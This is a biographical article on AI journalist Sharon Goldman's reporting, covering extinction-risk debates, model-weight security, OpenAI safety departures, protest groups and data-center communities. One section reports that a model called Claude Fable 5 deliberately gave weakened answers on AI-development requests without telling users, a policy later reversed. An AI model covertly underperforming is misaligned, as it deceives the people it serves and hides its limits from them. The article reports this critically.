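# The career of AI journalist Sharon Goldman

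## Freelance work and the AI beat at VentureBeat, to March 2024

Sharon Goldman is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence. She worked for years as a freelance writer, mainly on business technology, before joining the technology news site VentureBeat in April 2022. She moved to Fortune in March 2024. Roush (2026), in *Fortune's Goldman departing to start new venture*, reported on June 10, 2026 that she was leaving the magazine. She launched her new venture, an independent newsletter and podcast called Ground Level AI, the same month.

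Goldman's beat, or regular reporting subject, has been AI in all three places. Much of it concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also includes AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, intended or not. Some people in AI safety worry most about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A main theme of Goldman's reporting at VentureBeat became how seriously to take that possibility and who funds the people who warn of it.

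### Freelance years

Goldman graduated from George Washington University. She freelanced for CIO.com, Business Insider, Adweek, Modern Jeweler, Workspan and ALM Media's Law.com, according to Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalism. In her April 2022 introduction to VentureBeat's readers, she also named Forbes.com, Shopper Marketing and CMSWire, and said she had covered business-to-business technology for over a decade. A speaker biography from the conference organizer HumanX also lists the consulting firm Deloitte, so at least some of her freelance writing was for a company rather than a newsroom.

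Some of that work covered AI as a business tool. In August 2022 Goldman recalled, in VentureBeat's *My DALL-E dilemma*, that she had often written about companies using AI to personalize advertising, cut accounting costs, automate supply chains or build better chatbots. These were narrow uses, and most used what she later called traditional AI, software that finds patterns in a company's data and makes predictions from them. Her readers were executives who wanted to know what to buy or try, and they had little need to know how a neural network learns. By her own account, Goldman did not know much about that either.

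On May 2, 2026, Goldman published a post titled "Tech has been killing my jobs for decades. I'm still here" in *AI Side Notes*, the personal newsletter she kept while at Fortune. In the subtitle, she remarked that she had somehow ended up covering the technology that is supposed to put most people out of work.

### Learning the beat

Goldman joined VentureBeat in mid-April 2022 as "senior editor and writer"; by the time she left, Talking Biz News gave her title as senior reporter. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a model that produces realistic images from a written description. The site's lead AI writer, Kyle Wiggers, had left for TechCrunch before she could ask him anything. "I was panicking," she wrote that December in VentureBeat's *From DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT*. She had expected a learning curve, as on any new beat, but found she had missed a decade of progress in machine learning, computer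 vision and language processing. She asked the people who contacted her to give her six months and, until then, to explain everything from the beginning.

In her first newsletter for the site, she asked outside experts what DALL-E 2, then widely discussed, meant for businesses. Much of her later work took the same approach. One of the experts, the University of Texas computer scientist Peter Stone, warned against confusing the ability to generate realistic images with understanding, and did not regard DALL-E 2 as a significant step toward the field's long-term goals.

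By August the panic had become uncertainty about how to cover AI. In *My DALL-E dilemma*, Goldman agreed with Kevin Roose of The New York Times that journalists explain AI badly because they fall back on science fiction, with references to Skynet and headlines about robots on the march. Her own difficulty was that she had no settled way to judge between the Twitter threads despairing about bias and energy use and the posts cheering every new model. She wanted to write stories that were entertaining and also "accurate and unbiased", and she admitted she was afraid of getting it all wrong.

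Goldman's first big test was *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution*, a 2022 VentureBeat story on a decade of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In October 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, advised by Geoffrey Hinton, had won an image recognition contest with AlexNet, a network far more accurate than earlier systems. The contest used ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li had created. Goldman interviewed Hinton, Li and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, about what the decade had taught and what would come next, and contrasted their views with those of two persistent critics.

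They disagreed about whether success at recognizing images and producing text amounted to progress toward general intelligence. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought it did not. He had written in 2012 that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a ladder does not get anyone to the moon. Ten years later he still saw little progress on causal understanding or reasoning, and he favored combining neural networks with older, rule-based AI. The linguist Emily Bender accepted that 2012 had brought a breakthrough in classifying images but called any grander claim hype. Hinton and LeCun replied that progress had not hit a wall and was, if anything, speeding up. LeCun did not think that making the models bigger would be enough, however, so on that point he was closer to Marcus than the exchange suggests. Li found the extremes on both sides "a bit contrived". OpenAI released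 ChatGPT before the end of the year, and Hinton and LeCun had the stronger case on the narrower question of pace.

In December Goldman looked back on her work in one of her first AI Beat columns, a first-person series about the news and her work covering it. She counted over 120 stories in nine months. She listed as failures that she had missed AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and had come late to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose open release had an immediate effect. For 2023 she resolved to follow the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's guidelines for reporting on robots and AI, to keep a beginner's mind and, "unlike ChatGPT", to admit when she did not know something. She thanked the founder, Matt Marshall, and the managing editor, Dan Muse, whom she had worked with at CIO.com, for letting her make the beat her own.

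The selection in VentureBeat's *My 13 favorite AI stories in 2022*, a January 2023 column, shows how broad Goldman had made the AI beat. Its subjects include John Deere's two decades of collecting farm data, the model The New York Times used to decide when a reader meets the paywall, software said to read emotions from faces and voices, and the 50-member research team that Meta cut in its November 2022 layoffs. Most of the stories are for people who run technology in companies, and existential risk hardly features.

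### The extinction debate

That changed in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of AI systems beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several thousand others signed. VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate* gave most of its space to the objections. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter fed the hype and would help the companies it was meant to restrain. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics in Berlin, said that safe products come from regulation and audits, not an arbitrary slowdown, and that the signatories had ignored the law the European Union was already writing. Bender said the dangers had always come from concentrated power, the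 reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments, rather than from AI that was too powerful.

Marcus is the most interesting figure in the story because he signed the letter while still holding that large language models were shallow and nowhere near general intelligence. He thought they could do real damage anyway, and he wanted the public conversation. So one could support the pause without believing that superintelligence was close. The reporting was thin, since the piece took its comments on the letter from Twitter and other publications. The only interview VentureBeat had done itself, with the former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian, was from the day before and was about a senator's remarks on ChatGPT.

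Two months later hundreds of experts, including the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Statement on AI Risk, a short warning that advanced AI carried a risk of extinction. The next day, May 31, 2023, VentureBeat published a much better-sourced story on researchers who rejected the warning. Sara Hooker, head of the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, said that existential risk had been a fringe topic at a large machine-learning conference that month, and that the few who raised it felt marginalized. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology conceded that a person can worry about distant and present dangers at once, but argued that research money and attention are limited, so what goes to one does not go to the other. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face saw a commercial motive, because companies that present themselves as guardians against catastrophe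 are well placed to write the rules that govern them.

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, said that organizations that warn of extinction have a different financial incentive, because they raise money by persuading donors that the danger is real. He did not doubt their sincerity, and he said that researchers like him have a similar incentive, since they win grants by promising benefits.

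These arguments are about priorities and do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Riedl came closest to addressing that question when he said he had not yet seen evidence he found highly credible. The claim that most AI researchers were not much concerned was based on the interviewees' observations of their colleagues, not on a survey. The story included no response from any of the statement's signatories.

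In June, Goldman interviewed Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor whose work on machine translation helped lead to the design behind ChatGPT. In the resulting VentureBeat article, *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, Cho objected to press coverage that treated the forecasts of two famous men, Hinton and Bengio, as authoritative when thousands of people had built the field together. He did not call the two irrational, but said that anyone who forecasts the future has to choose how probable each outcome is and how bad it would be, and that neither choice is hard science. He was also disappointed that senators at recent AI hearings had heard no concrete proposal on existing harms and benefits, such as military uses and health care.

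Cho agreed with what Hooker had said "in your article", so the same reporter wrote both pieces. The May story says critics think that talk of existential risk comes "to the detriment of a necessary focus on current, measurable AI risks". Goldman repeated those words in columns in December 2023 and January 2024 and in a news story in March 2024, which links both pieces to her. The phrase fairly summarizes what Hooker and Riedl had told VentureBeat, but by reusing it as background, Goldman gave readers one side's complaint each time the subject came up.

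The interviewer also told Cho that it seemed strange that "Effective Altruism folks" were funding many of these petitions behind the scenes. Cho answered that he was no fan of effective altruism and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a savior complex. Members of the movement try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and a wealthy and influential part of it had come to see preventing an AI catastrophe as one of the most important goals. The interviewer's remark was based on a statement, cited in an editor's note, by the Center for AI Safety, which had released the May statement, that it received over 90 percent of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That grantmaker's money came mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, prominent donors in the movement.

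### Model weights and effective altruism

Goldman returned to the same subject six months later, in a VentureBeat article published on December 15, 2023, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Weights are the numbers attached to the connections in a neural network. They are set during training and determine how well the model performs, so a thief who copies the file gets the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told her that he spent almost half his time protecting the one file that held the weights of Claude, the company's model. He was worried less about lost intellectual property than about criminals, terrorists or hostile states getting the technology.

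Her other main source was a new report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. RAND's researchers had identified about 40 ways to steal weights, including unauthorized physical access to systems, compromised credentials and attacks through suppliers, and had evidence that attackers already used such methods.

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, was not alarmed by the models available at the time, but he thought it plausible that within two years models would matter to national security, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon.

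Supporters of open models questioned how much secrecy would achieve. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had found limited evidence on how much danger open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face argued that software becomes secure when anyone can inspect it. Heather Frase of Georgetown University objected to the comparison with software because faulty open-source software mostly hurts the people who install it, whereas open weights can hurt strangers, such as victims of deepfake identity theft. Clinton agreed that the open models of 2023 did not pose the biggest risks, and concluded that governments should regulate frontier models first.

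The day after the story appeared, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on President Biden's AI executive order, issued that autumn, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. Goldman had used the order as evidence that concern about weights was widespread. On December 19, in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, she told readers that she had at least partly missed the story. She wrote that the RAND report's five authors all had strong connections to effective altruism and that Open Philanthropy had helped fund the report. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Clinton ran a book club on information security for people aligned with the movement.

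Nevo replied that the overlap was unsurprising, because until recently effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI security. He found Politico's tone conspiratorial. He said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order, and that its provisions on weights repeated voluntary commitments the White House had obtained months before the report. Goldman still thought readers should know the beliefs and funding behind such advice. Her column showed that sources she had presented as separate belonged to one network, but it gave no reason to doubt the 40 methods of attack.

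She returned to the question in January 2024, speaking to people outside the movement for VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, did not believe that language models threatened human existence, but Cohere still protected its weights for business reasons, as did AI21 Labs. The political analyst Ian Bremmer thought it wrong to attribute the push for security only to cynical business motives. But he also saw a problem in the movement's reasoning, because once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks insignificant.

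Her most contentious story, *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, appeared in VentureBeat that March. Citing at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge, she reported that staff at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told her that he understood the scientists' apprehension, but that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work the executive order required.

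The agency appointed Christiano as head of AI safety the following month. A report quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called Goldman's story "controversial" and treated the staff opposition as rumor. It also noted Christiano's estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI development ends in "doom". Goldman wrote about such estimates, known as p(doom), again in 2026. Her sources may still have been right about the opposition, since managers can overrule their staff. But she didn't say how many people were threatening to resign, and "revolt" was a strong word for a claim based on two unnamed sources.

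### Leaving VentureBeat

Goldman announced her departure later in March 2024, after a trip to California for the chipmaker Nvidia's annual conference. In her farewell column for VentureBeat, she called AI the best beat in technology and said she would keep covering it elsewhere. The site had assigned her the beat six months before ChatGPT's release, and she had since written hundreds of articles about the people and companies behind generative AI. She described herself as a good listener who had learned from engineers, executives, lawyers and professors, and who still relied on experts in industry and academia. She said she strove for "balanced and nuanced reporting" on a field she found increasingly hyped and confusing, and hoped she had provided it.

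## Reporting on AI companies and safety at Fortune, 2024 to 2026

The earliest story on Goldman's Fortune author page is dated March 28, 2024, about a week after her farewell to VentureBeat's readers. It was about why Amazon's multibillion-dollar alliance with Anthropic did not secure Amazon's lead in cloud computing. Her next two stories covered senior AI staff leaving Meta and corporate customers' preference for OpenAI's GPT-4 over open-source models. VentureBeat's readers had mostly wanted to know what AI could do for their companies. At Fortune, Goldman wrote much more about the finances and executives of AI companies and the people who quit them. The page lists about 300 bylines, or two to three a week until she left in June 2026.

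Much of her coverage was ordinary business news, such as funding rounds, cloud earnings and product launches. In October 2024, for example, she and Amanda Gerut covered the server maker Super Micro, whose auditor had resigned because it no longer trusted management.

Goldman also co-wrote Eye on AI, Fortune's AI newsletter, taking turns with the magazine's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, and other reporters. Each edition had an essay by that day's writer, a list of Fortune's recent AI stories and a digest of AI news. In the April 16, 2026 edition, Nolan (2026) wrote about the gap between what the industry believes it is building and what the public thinks it is getting, and the list included two of Goldman's stories.

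Goldman expressed opinions in the newsletter that she kept out of her news stories. In one of her first columns for Fortune, on April 30, 2024, she asked whether the companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI should also decide if it is safe. The headline of her May 27, 2025 column took a firmer position, that the public deserves to know when an AI model misbehaves and to understand what the misbehavior means. That December she called Silicon Valley's response to the backlash against AI "tone-deaf".

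### Departures and deadlines at OpenAI

Goldman had been at *Fortune* for seven weeks when Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), resigned. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, published on May 17, 2024, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the reasons he gave on X. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control future AI systems smarter than people. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

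The story was quick and short, with no comment from OpenAI, but Goldman and Kahn included Sutskever's farewell post from a few days earlier. In it, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The team's two heads had left in the same week with very different public assessments of the company.

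That August, Goldman (2024) tried to show in *Exodus at OpenAI* how many others had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told her that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Goldman attributed the estimate to him in the headline. Five weeks later, she wrote an article with Kahn and Kali Hays that stated the figure as fact, named no source, and applied it to OpenAI's "safety researchers" in general. Readers of the second article could not tell that the figure might have come from one person's estimate for a narrower group.

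That second article, published on October 1, 2024, otherwise had far more original reporting. For *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) interviewed current and former employees and others with inside knowledge of the company. All asked for anonymity because their contracts or exit agreements had nondisclosure clauses. Murati, the chief technology officer, had announced her resignation the week before, on the same day as two senior research executives.

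According to the reporters' sources, OpenAI scheduled its launch event for GPT-4o, a model that works with voice and images as well as text, for May 13 to draw attention away from Google's developer conference the next day. That left nine days for safety assessments, and some people worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but told them this date could not move. The testing was not complete by the launch, although the team's preliminary view was that the model was safe.

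Afterwards, one source said, a researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, which is a model's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had promised not to release any model with a "high" risk rating, and it had rated GPT-4o "medium". The company replied that the later, higher scores came from a flaw in the tests, and that only its safety and readiness processes determined when it released a model. It did not dispute the nine days in the statements the reporters quoted.

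The Wall Street Journal had already published parts of that account, and Fortune confirmed them with several sources. The three reporters added an account of a similar dispute over o1, a model built for harder reasoning that OpenAI had released in September. Some staff thought the model performed too inconsistently and wasn't safe enough. Altman pushed for a fast release, largely to impress investors in a funding round that would value the company at $150 billion. The team that normally makes a model safer and more helpful before its release was still refining o1 weeks after the launch.

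The evidence for the o1 dispute is thinner. The article opens with the claim that "many" OpenAI staff thought the model was not ready, but nearly all the details further down come from one source. OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone, who said the company had evaluated o1 rigorously. A spokesperson for Murati denied that the pressure had anything to do with her leaving. Some employees told the reporters they were glad to see colleagues they found too academic or too worried about safety leave, because they expected fewer fights.

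### Meta and the Alexandr Wang cover story

Goldman covered Meta regularly from her first week at Fortune. In November 2024 she published a magazine feature on how Mark Zuckerberg had rebuilt the company around Llama, its family of openly available models. By the next summer that strategy was in trouble. In June 2025 Zuckerberg put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, to run all of Meta's AI work. Goldman wrote or co-wrote four pieces about the effort that month. In a Fortune newsletter column, she argued that Zuckerberg had a talent problem that money alone was unlikely to solve.

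Her cover story on Wang came out online on July 23 and in the August/September issue. Sen (2025), the editor in charge of Fortune's features, compared it in the newsletter *The whiz kid economy* with the magazine's 2009 profile of Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg was then the world's youngest self-made billionaire, a title Wang later held.

In *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta's AI dream team*, Goldman (2025) reported on an internal memo she had obtained, in which Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight". She told readers that the word has no agreed definition but usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Zuckerberg gave no date, but argued that Meta was well placed to get there because it had more computing power than smaller labs. A source familiar with the negotiations told Goldman that Zuckerberg had approached Wang in April, the month in which Meta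 released Llama 4 and was accused of inflating the model's test scores, which it denied.

Wang was an unusual choice because he was an entrepreneur who had never run a company that built large language models. Scale AI sold labeled data, examples that people tag and sort to train models. The investor Alex Ren told Goldman that Wang's background was an advantage because Meta had been wrong to let scientists and product managers lead its AI teams. Wang also had to decide whether Meta should keep giving away its models' weights, a question Goldman knew well from her 2023 reporting on the security of weights.

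The article is friendlier to Wang than its evidence warrants. Sarah Guo, who called him "11/10 smart and ambitious", had let him start Scale AI in her pool house. Ren had several friends on the new team, and two other admirers had worked for Wang. Goldman did not quote Wang. The most useful remark came from a Meta research scientist outside the new group, who gave readers a way to judge it by saying that if it made big leaps within six months, "everything can be justified". Within a month, according to Fortune (2025), Wang was reorganizing the division again, at least one team reportedly faced closure, and analysts were saying that investors cared mainly about whether AI would sell more advertising.

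### AI Side Notes

While at Fortune, Goldman also wrote a personal newsletter, AI Side Notes. She described it as a "behind-the-scenes notebook" for insights, extra reporting and quick thoughts that did not make it into her Fortune stories, according to its entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory. It was free, came out about once a week, and had reached 58 issues by early March 2026.

Some of Goldman's posts described how a story reaches a reporter, which news articles usually leave out. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, a chief executive with a large online following, told her he was writing an article to explain to the average person what was happening in AI and how it would affect them, and asked whether Fortune ran opinion pieces. The essay went viral, and Goldman wrote in the title of her post that she was glad she had waited to read it. Later that month she told her readers that Anthropic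 had given her an exclusive interview with Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's most advanced models. This is useful for readers to know because a lab that grants an exclusive also chooses the reporter and the timing.

She titled the post about Graham "Oops, I missed it again" and wrote in the subtitle that being immersed in AI had not made its turning points any easier to predict. The "again" fits, since she had admitted to similar misses at VentureBeat. When she wrote the post, she had followed the field full time for almost four years, so inexperience no longer explained the miss.

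Goldman also tried out products and wrote about them more bluntly than in the magazine. Three days before the "Oops" post, she compared AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to a toddler who needs supervision, though she added "for now". In April she said Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was "not even close" to ready for people like her, because she could only get started with a developer beside her. Two months later she reported in Fortune that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, managed tens of thousands of agents at once on some days. The two accounts are compatible because Goldman was describing an ordinary user's first day with a tool that Cherny knew far better.

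### Pause AI and Stop AI

Goldman wrote about existential risk less often at Fortune than she had at VentureBeat, and some of the news she reported was hopeful. In January 2026 she reported that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had become more optimistic by "a big margin" because he thought he had found a fix for AI's biggest risks.

On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. He had taken part in the online forums of two protest groups, but both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Five days later, Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) explained who the groups were.

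Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to halt what the group calls dangerous frontier AI. The group takes its name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, and the institute is now its largest single funder. Goldman had earlier reported on who pays for warnings about AI. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organization, Pause AI US. Two former participants in Pause AI, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, started Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience.

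The suspect had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server over two years. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Pause AI said none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said he had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was a firm yes.

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence.

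Goldman's outside experts disagreed about how much responsibility the groups bear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can still radicalize young, anxious people. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it was too easy to confuse people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, so he recommended engaging with such groups.

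The facts Goldman gathered do not show that either group radicalized the suspect. His question to Stop AI suggests that he already had violence in mind when he arrived. Weiss-Blatt's argument also applies to any warning of a terrible danger, so it doesn't help determine whether the warning is true. Her argument is stronger in the case of Kirchner, who had helped found one of the groups.

Goldman left the disagreement open in the magazine. Four days later, in the subtitle of a post on AI Side Notes, she wrote that both groups say they reject violence, "but the full picture is more complicated". That is fair for Stop AI but harder to justify for Pause AI, which prohibits violence and whose American leader had thrown out the people who wanted to break the law. Still, the reporting was more balanced than VentureBeat's May 2023 story on the extinction warning, because this time Goldman interviewed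 the people under criticism (Elmore and Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders) and gave them plenty of space.

### Anthropic and the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Goldman reported in Fortune that Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws far faster than companies could patch them. Anthropic had at first judged its Mythos models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding such flaws. On June 9 it released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with new safeguards, just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing.

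The next day, as news of her departure from Fortune came out, Goldman published *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (2026). It reported on a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's safety testing. When users asked for help with dangerous biology or hacking, Fable 5 passed them to a weaker model and told them so. When they asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and argued that it avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules.

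Anthropic had therefore published the policy but hidden each use of it. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited it. Most of the criticism Goldman reported came from social media. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Yacine Jernite had suspected much the same three years earlier. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would continue using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

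Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help or none. His complaint did not distinguish the open restrictions on biology from the hidden ones on AI development, and neither did Goldman's story. She interviewed Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, on the day of the release, but the interview did not cover the hidden restrictions. Anthropic did not answer her request for comment before the story appeared.

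Anthropic answered later, and Goldman rewrote the top of the article. Goldman (2026) reported in the new version, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the company would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The programmer Simon Willison credited Maxwell Zeff of WIRED with the scoop on the reversal, though Anthropic had sent WIRED and Fortune nearly the same statement. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. The reversal addressed the secrecy that Lambert had objected to, but Howard's objection still stood because Anthropic kept the limits.

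## Reporting from communities near AI data centers, 2025 to 2026

AI companies were building data centers on an enormous scale, and from late 2025 Goldman reported from the places where they built. An AI data center is a very large building or campus of computers for training and running AI models. Developers need hundreds of contiguous acres, high-voltage power lines with spare capacity and, in some cases, a great deal of water for cooling. Cities seldom have that much open land beside a transmission line, so developers go to the countryside. Goldman said in *What the AI datacenter build out looks like from the ground up*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, that the officials they meet there are typically part-time and inexperienced with projects of this size.

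Her reporting became the Fortune series *When AI Comes to Town*. The series centers on four stories from Arizona, Louisiana, Michigan and Texas, published between December 2025 and June 2026.

### Hassayampa Ranch, Arizona

In *At the edges of the AI data center boom*, Goldman (2025) wrote about 2,000 acres of desert 50 miles west of Phoenix. Anita Verma-Lallian, a land developer and film producer, had bought the property that May for $51 million, with backing from the billionaire Chamath Palihapitiya and other technology investors. She planned a campus that would use 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough for over a million homes, and cost as much as $25 billion. She had no tenant yet, but said six to eight large companies were interested in looking at the site.

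The neighbors in Tonopah, an unincorporated community, rely on private wells, and they worried about water, noise and property values. Cherisse Campbell, who breeds heritage turkeys, collected nearly 200 signatures online, and Tonya Pearsall got another 100 by going door to door. Kathy and Ron Fletcher, retirees in their seventies, were the only residents who drove to Phoenix for the hearing on a weekday morning in December. The Maricopa County Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for an amendment that let Verma-Lallian apply for industrial zoning.

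Arizona's water rules had helped Verma-Lallian get the land. Earlier owners had planned thousands of homes there, but large housing projects need a state certificate of assured water supply, and regulators had stopped issuing new ones about three years before. Data centers don't need the certificate for zoning, though they can use as much water as a housing development or more. Verma-Lallian's water lawyer said the project would have to follow the state's groundwater laws, and that nobody could estimate its water use well until it had a site plan and a tenant. Verma-Lallian promised to keep the buildings back from houses and asked people to consider "the greater good".

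Goldman wrote that locals could do little, but she also reported that officials in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, had voted down a data center that same month. Residents had protested the project, which former Senator Kyrsten Sinema supported. Tonopah had a few hundred people near the site and no city council of its own, and this probably mattered more than any general tendency for developers to win. The county gave Hassayampa Ranch its final zoning approval in April 2026, according to AZ Big Media, a business publisher that welcomed the decision.

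### Meta's Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana

Goldman visited northeast Louisiana in February 2026, about a year after Meta began building there. In *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*, Goldman (2026) described a site of 2,250 acres, up to five miles long, among soybean and cotton fields. Meta had announced the data center, Hyperion, in December 2024 as a $10 billion project. The $27 billion in the headline comes from a financing deal in October 2025.

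Louisiana bought the land in 2006, hoping to attract an auto plant. In early 2024, executives of the power company Entergy learned that Meta was looking for a southern site, and they quickly put together an offer with Governor Jeff Landry. Meta got a sales tax exemption on its servers and equipment. It also pays a negotiated annual fee instead of full property taxes, and the fee depends on how much it invests and how many people it hires. Several residents told Goldman that officials had settled most of this before the public understood how big the project was.

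Most of the people she interviewed were not trying to stop Hyperion, but they disagreed about who was benefiting. Tim and Lindsey Allen had opened a taco restaurant and were catering for one of the main contractors. Katie and Logan Stewart had put more than $40,000 of their savings into a food truck, then lost over half their daily orders when another contractor hired an out-of-state caterer. Erika James, who rents in a mobile home park half an hour away, received an eviction notice after paying rent a day late. The property owner told her husband that the park needed room for other tenants.

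Meta replied that its contractors needed a caterer able to feed thousands of people, and that local vendors still supplied more than 600 meals a day. Rob Cleveland, who runs the regional development authority, called the complaints about traffic and housing "completely valid" but those about jobs "silly".

The dispute over jobs concerns a comparison Goldman made on the podcast. She said Meta had spoken of perhaps 500 permanent jobs, whereas the auto plant would have brought two to three thousand. On these numbers, Hyperion would employ between a sixth and a quarter as many people as the plant. Her Fortune story confirms the 500 figure, which was in Meta's original announcement. The auto plant figure has less support, appearing in the magazine only when Cleveland imitates critics who ask why he isn't recruiting car factories with 3,000 long-term jobs. He answered that such projects "don't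 really exist anymore" and that the region lacked the workers for them. The parish was not choosing between the two projects, since no carmaker had come in 18 years.

Construction provided far more jobs. About 3,700 workers were connected to the site in March, and that number was expected to peak at 5,000. Many came from elsewhere, and Goldman could not determine what would remain after they left. In July, a Fortune (2026) article on a further expansion of Hyperion cited her reporting on rents and attempted evictions. It also quoted a bus company owner whose fleet had grown from 40 coaches to 102.

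### Saline Township, Michigan

In *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*, Goldman (2026) explained why Saline Township, a farming community outside Ann Arbor, could not stop a data center by voting against it. The developer, Related Digital, wanted the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a 21-million-square-foot campus, which became part of Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's infrastructure program. Residents put up signs and pleaded with officials to refuse. In September 2025 the planning commission rejected the rezoning. The land was zoned for agriculture, much of it was prime farmland, and the plan conflicted with the township's development map. The township board then voted 4–1 against the rezoning.

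Two days later, on September 12, Related Digital and the landowners sued. They alleged exclusionary zoning, which means that a community has unreasonably barred a legitimate use of land. Saline Township had no industrial zone, so a data center could not legally be built anywhere in the township. This made it easier to sue than a township that had zoned some land for industry. The plaintiffs argued that a data center was a "necessary" use and that the township could not exclude it altogether.

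The township's lawyers recommended a settlement. They warned that the developer might get around local zoning anyway by working with the University of Michigan, which is not bound by it in the way private builders are. Kelly Marion, the township clerk, said the insurer would cover only a limited amount of the legal defense, and that homeowners could owe tens of thousands of dollars if the township kept fighting and lost. Marion, who had cast the only vote for the project, told Goldman that she did not favor a data center but did not believe the township could beat Related Digital.

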